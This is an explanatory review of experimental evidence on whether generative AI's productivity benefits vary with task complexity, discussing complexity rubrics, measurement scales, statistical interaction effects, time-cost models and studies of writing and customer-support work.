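# Do the benefits of generative AI assistance depend on task complexity? Evidence from experiments on simple and complex tasks

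## What counts as a complex task and how a benefit is measured

Generative AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produce text, computer code and other material from instructions in ordinary language. Since 2023, economists and other researchers have run experiments in which only some workers get such a system. The tasks range from polishing an email to maintaining a large software project, and on most of them AI has saved time, improved the result, or both. The benefit varies widely between experiments, and task complexity is one suspected reason.

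The benefit of generative AI assistance could shrink as tasks become more complex, if simple tasks need only one obvious request while complex ones need skilful instructions and several rounds of correction. It could also stay about the same, or grow because harder tasks leave more room for help. Testing these possibilities requires a definition of complexity and a measure of benefit, and researchers have used several of each.

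### How the experiments work

Suppose 400 people each have to write a press release. A computer randomly assigns 200 of them to work with a chatbot and the other 200, the control group, to work without one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else. If the chatbot group then finishes sooner or earns better grades, by more than luck would plausibly produce, AI caused the difference. Some experiments use recruits in an artificial setting, often online, where researchers control the task closely. Field experiments are more realistic because they take place inside firms during ordinary work, but it is harder to know exactly what each person was doing.

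Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, encouraged 504 British adults to use ChatGPT and told 537 others to avoid such tools, but could not fully enforce either request. They therefore report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between the two randomly assigned groups, whether or not each person complied. Comparing actual users with non-users would reintroduce self-selection, because keener or more able people may be more likely to use the chatbot.

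An intention-to-treat estimate understates the benefit of using AI when some of the encouraged group don't use it or some of the control group do. If AI raises a user's grade by 10 points, and 70% of the encouraged group use it against 10% of the control group, the intention-to-treat effect is 10 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 6 points. Haslberger and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. This dilution can also distort a comparison between tasks. If people use the chatbot for a hard task but not for an easy one, the measured benefit will be larger on the hard task even if the tool helps its users equally on both.

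### A rubric with four questions

Task complexity means, roughly, how much a task demands in specialist knowledge, open goals, interdependent parts and context. That wording follows del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of AI's effects on work by researchers at University College London, the International Labour Organisation and Oxford. They put four yes-or-no questions to each task:

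- Knowledge: does it require expertise beyond the first few years of university study or professional experience?
- Goal definition: are the objectives or the criteria of success unclear, or is the work open-ended? A "yes" here marks what is often termed goal ambiguity.
- Interdependence: does it have several parts that depend on one another so tightly that the failure of one ruins the whole?
- Resources and context: does it require extensive materials, several data sources, specialised tools or a lot of background information?

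Three or four "yes" answers make a task complex. Anything less makes it simple.

The rubric is relevant because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues link a task's complexity to how people use AI for it. Low-complexity tasks are single-step in the sense that, by their account, a typical user sees at once what to ask and gets most of the value "with little iteration or prompt engineering" (wording instructions for an AI model). Complex tasks, they write, "require iterative exploration and strategic prompting". But none of the rubric's four questions is about iteration or prompting, so the claim that high-scoring tasks need both is an assumption that has to be tested separately.

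Two of their published examples illustrate the scoring. The scores are given without reasons, but most of the reasons are easy to infer from the rubric's wording. The first example is a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which college-educated professionals wrote press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails in 20 to 30 minutes each. Knowledge gets a "yes", presumably because such documents take professional training. Goal definition gets a "no" because a press release has a recognisable purpose and form, interdependence because a clumsy paragraph does not spoil the rest, and context because the writer needs little beyond the brief. The total is one, so the task is simple.

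The second is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, some of whom developed and marketed a new product while others worked out a strategic recommendation. The task gets a "yes" for knowledge because it requires consulting expertise, for goal because no product idea is the single right one, and for interdependence because the choice of product constrains the marketing that follows. It gets a "no" for context. The total is three, so the task counts as complex.

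| Task in the experiment | Knowledge | Unclear goal | Interdependence | Context | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (emails, documents, meetings) | no | no | no | no | simple |
| Reading, writing and mathematics problems | no | no | no | no | simple |
| Professional writing | yes | no | no | no | simple |
| Programming a small web server | yes | no | no | no | simple |
| Customer support by chat | no | no | no | yes | simple |
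| Legal writing | yes | no | no | yes | simple |
| Management consulting | yes | yes | yes | no | complex |
| Academic analysis and policy proposals | yes | no | yes | yes | complex |
| Strategy for small businesses | no | yes | yes | yes | complex |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues assigned these labels on conceptual grounds, without reference to the results. This was the right approach because calling a task simple when AI did well on it would make the benefits depend on complexity by definition.

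### Where the rubric gives way

The threshold of three "yes" answers for a complex task has no theoretical basis. Lowering it to two would make legal writing complex, and raising it to four would leave no complex tasks among the nine examples. The sum also gives each question the same weight, so tasks with quite different profiles share a label. Small-business strategy counts as complex although it requires no specialist knowledge, and academic analysis counts as complex although its goal is clear. All three complex examples have interdependent parts and none of the six simple ones do, so the question about interdependence alone would sort these nine studies the same way as the full rubric. A difference in AI's benefit between the two groups could therefore equally be a difference between tasks with and without tightly linked parts.

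A more practical problem is that the review labels whole studies rather than individual tasks. The consultants' strategic task asked for a recommendation that was either correct or incorrect, and it drew on several kinds of data. Scored alone, it would seem to deserve a "no" for goal ambiguity and a "yes" for context, the reverse of what the combined study received. It would still count as complex, but for a different reason, and the reason matters if an unclear goal is what limits AI's usefulness. Similarly, the first of the three tasks in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment was to correct the errors and soften the tone of an email. The review classifies the whole experiment as complex, although it gives "drafting generic emails" as an example of a simple task.

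Legal work is the clearest example of how similar a "simple" and a "complex" set of tasks can be. Choi and colleagues had law students draft a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The review gives that set two "yes" answers, which makes it simple. Schwarcz and colleagues had law students write an email, a research memo, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion and a letter, and the review classifies that set as complex. But a non-disclosure agreement is a contract, and both sets include a legal memo. The second set may have been harder, but the descriptions do not make that obvious, and one more "yes" would have made the first set complex too.

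A task can be difficult and still count as "simple" in this scheme. The review's simple group includes reading chest X-rays, which takes radiologists years of training but involves a definite question and a self-contained image. It also includes competitive debating, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss debating as an example of work with ambiguous objectives and interdependent parts. They concede that a sharp line cannot always be drawn. The rubric is more useful as a list of questions about what might matter than as a way to sort the literature into two groups.

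### Counting parts, judging difficulty, timing people

An older approach counts features of the task instead of relying on judgement. In *Task complexity* (1986), the management scholar Robert Wood broke every task into products, acts and information cues. The product is what the work produces, such as a decision or a document. Acts are the steps that lead to it, and cues are the pieces of information a person must consider. From these he derived three kinds of complexity. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and cues, coordinative complexity with the relations among them, and dynamic complexity with changes in either during the work.

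Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, turned this into a scoring method for experiments in which people make decisions with AI advice. In their worked example, a person must predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The file lists race, gender, age, number of prior offences, name of the charge, degree of the charge and days in custody. An AI prediction is the eighth cue, so component complexity is 8. The person makes an initial decision, reviews the prediction and makes a final decision, which gives a coordinative complexity of 3. Nothing changes midway, so dynamic complexity is 0. Wood's theory allows a weighted sum of the three:

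overall complexity = α × component + β × coordinative + γ × dynamic

Nobody knows what the weights α, β and γ should be, so Salimzadeh and colleagues keep the three numbers apart.

Counting a task's cues and acts is more reproducible than a yes-or-no verdict on complexity, but it produces some odd results. The AI's prediction counts as a cue and reviewing it counts as an act, so adding AI assistance raises the task's complexity score. For an experiment on AI assistance, it makes sense to score the task as the control group performs it. The method also counts repeated cases as extra steps. One quality-control exercise with 210 questions scores 420 for coordinative complexity, though it mostly repeats the same judgement. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) describes coordinative complexity as the relationships and interdependencies between a task's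 parts, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. On that description, 210 unconnected judgements would score low. No version of the count measures how unclear a task's goal is.

Economists have tended to define complexity by how hard a task is to learn. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu, distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones. In hard-to-learn tasks, many context-dependent factors affect the decision and there is no objective measure of the outcome. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but warns that even this may be too high because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues drew on Acemoglu's distinction for their rubric. Without an objective measure of success,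 however, graders will struggle to judge whether AI improved the work, so gains are hardest to detect on the tasks where Acemoglu expects them to be smallest.

Haslberger and colleagues instead define complexity as how difficult a task is for a person of average cognitive ability without technological help. They separate this from ambiguity, the extent to which a task lacks a correct answer. Answering factual questions about a demanding text can therefore be very complex but quite unambiguous. Under the four-part rubric, the clear goal would count towards classifying this task as simple, so researchers using different definitions could cite the same result as evidence for opposite conclusions. Average control-group scores provide an independent check on how the tasks are ranked, and in this experiment they matched the order the researchers had predicted. However, a task's difficulty for people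 does not indicate how difficult it is for AI.

Duration is the crudest definition of complexity and the easiest to apply. A task counts as more complex if people take longer to do it unaided. Duration tracks the other measures only loosely. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, used Wood's approach to build three factory-management tasks with complexity scores of 3, 9 and 31. In a pilot, the tasks took 91, 184 and 357 seconds, so the last task scored about ten times as high as the first but took about four times as long. A task can also take a long time merely because it is repetitive, like copying out 400 addresses.

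### Time, quality and the choice of scale

Experiments measure the benefit of AI mainly by the time a task takes and the quality of the result, which independent graders usually judge against set criteria. Some divide quality by time and report output per minute. Time savings and gains in output per hour are easy to confuse. Someone who finishes in 40% less time produces 67% more per hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67, and either number may appear in a headline.

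The choice between minutes and percentages can reverse the answer to the whole question. Take two invented tasks on which AI leaves quality unchanged:

| | Without AI | With AI | Minutes saved | Time saved | Extra output per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Complex task | 120 minutes | 84 minutes | 36 | 30% | 43% |

AI saves seven times as many minutes on the complex task, but a larger percentage of the time on the simple one. Percentages are the better guide to where AI is more useful because they show how much time it saves per hour of work, which is 30 minutes for the ten-minute tasks and only 18 for the long task. Minutes saved per task matter to someone who has one task of each kind and can use AI for only one of them. They are a poor measure when complexity is also defined by duration, because AI can never save more than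 10 minutes on a ten-minute task, which builds in some link between complexity and benefit.

Quality has no natural unit, and percentage changes in a grade can mislead because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A rise from 2 to 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a 50% improvement, but if the same scale is numbered from 0 to 4, the same change is a rise from 1 to 2, or 100%. Many researchers therefore divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. ChatGPT raised grades by 0.8 points out of 5 on Haslberger and colleagues' email task, and by 0.4 points on a task that involved judging how persuasive two texts were. The first gain is twice the second in points but only about 1.5 times the second in SDs (0.61 versus 0.41), because grades on the second task were less spread out. The SD also depends on who took part, so the same improvement in the work is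 a larger fraction of an SD among similar people, such as consultants at one firm, than among a cross-section of the population.

Easy tasks are also subject to a ceiling effect. If the control group already averages 4.6 out of 5, AI can raise the average by at most 0.4, so a small measured benefit may be due only to the grading scale.

Because the answer depends so much on the scale, a researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the data can often get whichever answer looks more interesting. Preregistration limits that freedom by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Haslberger and colleagues preregistered the prediction that the performance gap between their two groups would widen as the tasks became more complex.

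### The comparison that answers the question

An experiment that finds a benefit on a complex task has shown that AI helps there. To show that it helps more, or less, than on simple tasks, researchers need the interaction effect:

interaction effect = (complex task with AI − complex task without AI) − (simple task with AI − simple task without AI)

If higher scores are better, a negative value means complexity lowers the benefit, and a positive value means complexity raises it. A value near zero means complexity makes little difference, provided the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large difference in either direction.

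An experiment that gives simple and complex tasks to comparable people, with the same AI and the same rules, removes most of the other differences that could affect this quantity. Combining a simple-task result from one experiment with a complex-task result from another leaves those differences in, as the two legal trials show. Participants in the "simple" trial used GPT-4, a 2023 model. Those in the "complex" trial used either o1-preview, a later OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, or Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. The students, graders and scoring also differed, so a gap between the two results can't be attributed to complexity alone.

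A result is usually called statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time were the true effect zero. Even within one experiment, finding a significant effect of AI on the simple task but not on the complex one does not show that AI helps more on the simple task. The difference between the two results may itself be well within the range of chance, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) pointed out in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*.

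R4DS's *Problems with the concept of statistical significance*, a page of textbook notes, includes two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 10. The first is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.012, and the second is not, with a p-value of about 0.32. The difference between them is 15. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14, and its p-value is roughly 0.29, so the data are quite compatible with no difference at all. Interaction effects are hard to estimate precisely because the difference is less certain than either estimate. An experiment large enough to show that AI helps may therefore be far too small to show where it helps more.

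The mistake is common among trained researchers. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. In 111, the claim rested on separate tests, one significant and one not. Only 48 compared the two effects directly and found a difference that supported the title. The risk is probably greater in research on complex tasks than in most other research. Complex tasks take longer, so the same budget pays for fewer participants, and a smaller sample makes the same true benefit less likely to be significant at the 5% level.

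Figliè and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether a chatbot's benefits depend on task complexity. They assigned managers in manufacturing and related industries to use either a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model or a conventional dashboard of charts and tables. Each person did all three tasks in the same order, from simplest to most complex. The chatbot reduced perceived mental workload overall and sped up the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as complexity rose, and neither group was consistently more accurate. This favours the first of the three answers, for this chatbot compared with this dashboard. Because the task order was fixed, practice or fatigue could account for part of the change. The analysis covers only 134 of the 234 people who entered the main study, so it is not an intention-to-treat comparison. Of the others, 49 did not finish and the researchers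 excluded 51, some for not following instructions.

Another weakness, shared by nearly every experiment of this kind, is that there is only one task at each level of complexity. The three tasks also differ in their questions and in the data they require, so these differences could contribute to the gaps between them. Recruiting more managers would have made the estimates of those gaps more precise, but it would not have shown whether complexity causes them. To find that out, researchers would need many tasks at each level, so that the peculiarities of individual tasks averaged out.

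## Why complexity could lower, leave unchanged or raise the benefit

Generative AI rarely makes a task disappear. Someone still has to explain the job to the AI model, check the result, and redo the work if the result is no good. Complexity lowers the benefit if these costs grow faster than the time the task takes by hand, and raises it if they grow more slowly. A simple account makes the comparison explicit:

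time with AI = specifying + checking + (chance of failure × time to redo)

The table applies it to some invented examples. After a failure, the worker does the whole task by hand.

| Illustrative task | By hand | Specifying | Checking | Chance of failure | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | 3 min | 1 min | 1 min | 5% | 2.15 min | 28% |
| Summary of a document | 20 min | 1 min | 2 min | 5% | 4 min | 80% |
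| Market analysis | 120 min | 10 min | 25 min | 50% | 95 min | 21% |
| Market analysis, better AI model | 120 min | 10 min | 25 min | 15% | 53 min | 56% |

The summary takes 1 + 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 minutes with AI, and the market analysis takes 10 + 25 + 0.5 × 120 = 95. Dividing by the time each task takes by hand shows where the difference comes from:

share of time saved = 1 − chance of failure − (specifying + checking) ÷ time by hand

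A 50% failure rate lowers the time saving by 50 percentage points whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. The saving on the market analysis is 59 points lower than on the summary, and 45 of those points come from failures. A more reliable model therefore restores much of the saving, even though the task is just as complex. The email, by contrast, gains little because one minute of prompting is a third of the time it takes to write the email without AI. A second minute would make AI slower than typing the reply.

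In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI published a calculation of almost the same form. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had experts compare AI's work with a human professional's. In a subset of 220 tasks, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing AI's version took 109. The experts preferred the work of GPT-5, a 2025 model, 39% of the time. If the professional redid the other 61%, a task would take about 360 minutes on average (4 of computing, 109 of review and 0.61 × 404 of redoing), a saving of 11%. The experts preferred the older GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, so using it would take longer than working without AI.

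These figures leave out the time needed to specify the task, because the prompts were already written, but they understate AI's benefit by counting work that loses to a professional's as a failure when it can still be usable. The experts who rated GPT-5's losing entries most often chose "acceptable but subpar". Win rates also change quickly from one model to the next. At a win rate of 85%, the same calculation gives a saving of 57%. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even a model that never failed could make this work at most 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing its output would still take time.

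### More to specify, more to check, more to go wrong

The argument for smaller gains on complex tasks is that both amounts subtracted in the formula grow: the time spent specifying the task and the time lost to failures. Experienced workers know a great deal about their jobs that their briefs leave out. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length on average, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A worker can reduce such failures by writing the context down, but this adds to the specifying time. The win rates of the models they tested were also highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

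*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest version of the argument that complexity lowers the benefit. It describes a "task-complexity polarization" in which automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, drawing on decades of automation research, much of it in aviation, and on user studies of early generative tools. An autopilot, for example, relieves pilots in straight flight, when they have little to do anyway, but adds work near landing, when they must reprogram it while starting the landing procedures and handling communication.

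In their account, generative AI makes hard tasks harder partly because the worker has to review something they did not write, which is tiring and makes it easy to lose track. The long outputs that might help most with a hard problem are also the most likely to contain errors, sometimes subtle ones that a human programmer would not make. A programmer who is stuck may also get several suggestions at once, which some found overwhelming. The most successful users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, split their problem into "microtasks" for it to work on, but splitting the problem was the demanding part, and Copilot did not help with that.

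Polarization is a stronger claim than smaller gains on hard tasks, since it means that AI can leave people worse off on them. The evidence for generative AI comes mainly from observing and interviewing people who used the tools of 2022 and 2023, with few measured comparisons of gains on easy and hard work. Some complaints were about code suggestions that appeared while the programmer was thinking, a problem chatbot users don't have. Part of the pattern may also arise because AI takes over the easy tasks, so the ones left for people are harder on average even though no single task has become harder.

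Human behaviour could further reduce the benefit on complex tasks if people check AI output less where it contains more errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites studies in which people relied more on AI advice on harder tasks, even where the advice was less accurate, and others in which people checked less carefully when tasks were complex and time was short.

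### What the model can do and what the worker can judge

The benefit of AI assistance may have no general relation to task complexity, because different things are hard for people and for AI models. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) observe in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that a language model can excel at some complex tasks and make mistakes on more basic ones. If so, the chance of failure depends less on complexity than on which side of the model's capability frontier a task falls, an idea that Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested on consultants.

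Checking time need not follow complexity either. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can check a long program in a minute, while a one-paragraph recommendation to enter a new market may take years to prove right or wrong. Huang and colleagues' model shows how much depends on the worker's ability to tell. In one illustration, AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker, alone, 75%. A worker who delegates the task, checks the result and redoes it after spotting an error succeeds with probability

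0.65 + 0.35 × (share of AI's errors the worker spots) × 0.75

This reaches 75%, the same as working alone, when the worker spots about 38% of the errors. Delegating produces worse work below that rate and better work above it. Complexity could change any of these numbers, but it won't necessarily make them all worse.

Tasks with many steps are a good test of the argument, because a chain of steps seems bound to multiply errors. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), AI can run several adjacent steps while a person works only on the last one. The cost of such a chain is the person's time on that last step divided by the product of all the steps' success rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step takes 10 minutes by hand and that the last step takes 6 minutes with AI:

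| Success rate per step | Three steps (30 min by hand) | Ten steps (100 min by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 min, 73% saved | 17 min, 83% saved |
| 70% | 17 min, 42% saved | 212 min, more than twice as slow |

Adding steps raises the benefit with the reliable model but eliminates it with the unreliable one. A worker using the unreliable model could still save about 41% by dividing the ten steps into chains of two or three. This works only if the worker can tell at each break whether everything so far is correct, so the number of steps may matter less than whether there are good places to stop and check. The example also favors long chains because it allows 6 minutes for review however much work there is to check.

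### More to save

People are slow and make mistakes on hard tasks, which leaves AI more room to help. For this reason, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that the gap between results with and without AI would widen as tasks got harder. For example, if a person working alone would score 6 out of 10 on an easier task and 3 on a harder one, a chatbot's draft that would score 7 on either adds one point on the easier task and four on the harder one. The argument depends on AI's performance falling more slowly than people's as tasks get harder. If both fall by the same amount, the gain stays the same.

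Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that customer-support workers gained more from AI on relatively rare problems, where they had less training and experience. Rare problems aren't necessarily complex, though. Lobentanzer also compares two programming trials and attributes their different results to complexity. In one, AI greatly sped up programmers who were all writing the same small piece of software. In the other, it slowed down developers who were working on large projects of their own. But these developers were veterans who knew their code well, so they had little time left to save, and familiarity could also help explain the difference. Giving such veterans an equally complex project that they had never seen could separate the two explanations. If complexity was the problem, AI should still slow them down.

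AI assistance can still save time on a complex task that needs several rounds of prompting, because a worker whose first attempt fails can prompt again instead of doing the task by hand. In the illustrative market analysis, each attempt takes 35 minutes of specifying and checking, and half of the attempts succeed. Prompting until one succeeds takes 35 ÷ 0.5 = 70 minutes on average. This saves 42% of the 120 minutes the analysis takes by hand, compared with 21% if the worker switches to manual work after one failed attempt. Repeated prompting is faster on average than working by hand as long as each attempt's chance of success is above 35 ÷ 120, or about 29%.

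Patwardhan and colleagues' figures give a similar threshold of about 28%. With repeated attempts, GPT-5 made the work 1.39 times as fast, up from 1.12 with one attempt, while using GPT-4o took more than twice as long as working by hand. This calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a better prompt may improve the odds. However, a model that failed because the task was beyond it will probably fail again.

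If AI saves proportionally more time on long tasks, the usual averages can fail to show this. Lijo constructs an example in which AI makes the typical task take about 10% longer but still cuts total working hours by about 10%, because long tasks account for so many of the hours.

### Quality, hidden errors and parallel work

The time account treats AI work that the checker accepts as equal in quality to work done by hand. It may be better or worse, and the time taken does not show which. The account also leaves out what the worker does while AI is running. A worker who waits 40 minutes for an AI agent loses that time only if they do nothing else with it. Complex tasks probably involve longer waits, so doing other work in the meantime could raise the benefit of AI more on complex tasks than on simple ones.

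Undetected errors are a more serious omission. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst saved more time, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures. Lijo therefore proposes reporting how much time an error must take up before AI no longer saves time overall. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, that threshold is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error.

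Lijo also models how long a worker should check a draft. If a draft has a 5% chance of an error that takes on average 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right if nobody catches it in time, Lijo's formula gives a best checking time of about 9 minutes, and 0.85% of finished work will contain an error. On a more complex task, errors might take twice as long to find. The best checking time would then rise only to about 11 minutes, but the share of finished work with an error would double to 1.7%, so an experiment that measured only time would miss most of the harm.

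### When a better AI lowers output

In Aouad and colleagues' model, workers respond to better AI by trying less hard. Output depends on the worker's effort plus a contribution from skill and AI, with diminishing returns. Workers stop adding effort when the extra output is no longer worth it. If AI is fully reliable and the worker's skill stays the same, AI replaces some effort without lowering output. But output can fall if AI sometimes contributes nothing and workers must decide how hard to try before they know whether it will help.

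Simple numbers illustrate one of their special cases. Without AI, an unskilled worker does the whole task, producing output worth 1 with effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. AI works 80% of the time. If it can do half the task, the worker does only the other half, because doing both halves would add output just 20% of the time. Average output is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If AI can do the whole task, the worker does nothing and average output is 0.8. If AI worked only 60% of the time, the worker would not trust it and would do everything, so output would again be 1.

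"Productivity" in this model means output, not output per hour. The idle worker produces 20% less but makes no effort, a trade some employers would accept. In the general version, more capable AI lowers output only if the returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate, and the problem disappears if the worker can judge AI's output perfectly before deciding how much to add. The model doesn't include complexity, but complexity could matter if it makes AI less reliable and its failures harder to spot.

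Aouad and colleagues also assume that skill grows with effort and decays over time. Relying on AI can then reduce output in the long run, particularly where skills are advanced or newly learned and fade quickly. The workforce may also split into two groups, as skilled workers notice AI's failures and keep practising while less skilled workers rely on it and fall further behind. These results come from assumptions about workers rather than measurements, but an experiment lasting an afternoon could not detect such an effect.

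### What employers expect

Managers seem inclined to think AI is less useful for complex work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm needed more capacity for entry-level work in the long term. They randomly assigned managers to read about either "standardised, clearly structured tasks", such as data maintenance, or tasks requiring professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Rost and Stephany expected complex tasks to be harder to delegate to AI, and errors in them to be harder to detect.

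Managers who read about standardised tasks rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring someone at 3.21 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Complexity lowered this rating by 0.54 points. It raised the rated importance of having a human review AI's output by only 0.15 points, but that rating already averaged 4.32 for standardised tasks and had little room to rise. The effect on the hiring rating did not clearly differ between firms that used AI more and firms that used it less.

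The complex scenario combined judgement, context and problem-solving, so the survey cannot show which of these deterred managers. It also recorded what managers said they would do in an imagined situation, not what AI achieved in their firms. Finally, the question was about using AI in place of a new employee, and a manager who would rather hire a person for complex work may still expect that person to benefit greatly from using AI.

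## Short, well-specified tasks: professional writing and customer support

The belief that generative AI helps most on simple tasks comes largely from a few early experiments with models that are now obsolete. The best known tested ChatGPT in early 2023, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Another studied a customer-support tool built on the older GPT-3. Both found that AI made people more productive, but neither included a complex task for comparison.

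### Press releases and delicate emails

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Examples in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* include a cover letter for a grant application and an email about a company reorganisation. Participants earned bonuses for good work. Three experienced professionals from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

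Everyone did the first task without help from the experimenters. Half of them then signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second task. The control group signed up for Overleaf, an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Noy and Zhang used the first task as a baseline to compare how much each person's results changed on the second.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and received an average grade of 3.8, while the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes and received 4.5. After adjusting for the first task, Noy and Zhang estimate that ChatGPT reduced the time taken by 11 minutes, or about 40%, and raised grades by 0.45 SD, or 18%. The SD figure is safer to rely on because the percentage depends on how the grading scale is numbered.

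These are intention-to-treat effects. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used the chatbot, as did 10–20% of the control group, so the offer raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. Dividing the 11-minute reduction by that gap suggests that ChatGPT saved roughly 16 to 18 minutes for the people who took up the offer.

How people used ChatGPT says more about complexity than how much time they saved. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first answer unedited, and 53% reported editing it. The editors worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of them for no more than two. Typical edits replaced a placeholder or moved a sentence. (Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write at one point that over two-thirds submitted ChatGPT's text without modification, which would be about right only if it included people who barely edited.)

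Editing ChatGPT's output made no detectable difference to quality. People who edited for longer did not get better grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw output did. This is strong evidence that the task took a single step, since one obvious request produced all the value the graders could detect.

But Noy and Zhang had already done much of the work that makes a task hard to hand over to AI. Each assignment came as a short, self-contained brief, so participants needed little time to specify the task. They also needed little time to check the output, because nobody verified facts and the writing did not depend on knowing a particular company or customer. The researchers acknowledged these limits and expected smaller gains in real jobs. They also speculated that several rounds of prompting could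 help with open-ended work, even when no single prompt would produce the finished product.

In a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, participants who were using ChatGPT in their jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among users in the experiment. Noy and Zhang suspect that real tasks are longer and more complex. About a third of the participants who weren't using it said that it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their customers or products. These are opinions, and the two ratings come from different sets of people. The complaint about missing context also concerns only one of the four factors in the complexity rubric.

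The gains also depended on the writer's skill. People with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points and saved about ten minutes. People with high grades saved a similar amount of time, but their grades stayed the same because they had little room to improve with GPT-3.5, even on a task that suited the model well.

### Suggestions during a support chat

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, served small businesses in the United States. During chats, an AI tool suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore, and linked to technical documents. Its developer had further trained GPT-3 on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more issues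 per hour, a 15% gain on the earlier average of 1.97. Customer satisfaction stayed about the same.

Customer support is simple under the rubric, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the questions as often complex. The average chat lasted 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The AI's suggestions appeared automatically, so agents spent no time writing prompts, however difficult the customer's problem was. The study therefore cannot show whether prompting is what limits how much AI helps with harder work.

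Managers chose which agents would get the tool and when, so the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues is wrong to list the study among randomised field trials. Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Access spread gradually because agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout for a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in agents who got the tool with the change over the same period in agents who had not. If an agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 issues per hour after getting the tool, while agents without it go from 1.8 to 2.0, the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 issues per hour.

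This method removes lasting differences between agents, which mattered because agents who later received the tool were already resolving 2.0 issues per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it. Without adjusting for individual agents and their experience, the estimated gain would have been 24%. The method cannot rule out that managers picked agents who were about to improve anyway. The company ran a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no information on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other agents. The 15% estimate is still fairly credible because productivity jumped in the first month of access and several other statistical methods gave similar results.

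The study's most useful evidence on complexity comes from sorting the chats by how common their topic was:

| Topic | Minutes saved per chat | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most common half of chats (payroll, taxes, account access) | 4–5 | about 10% |
| Moderately rare (75th to 90th percentile of rarity) | 5–6 | 14% |
| Rarest 10% of chats | 4 | 11% |

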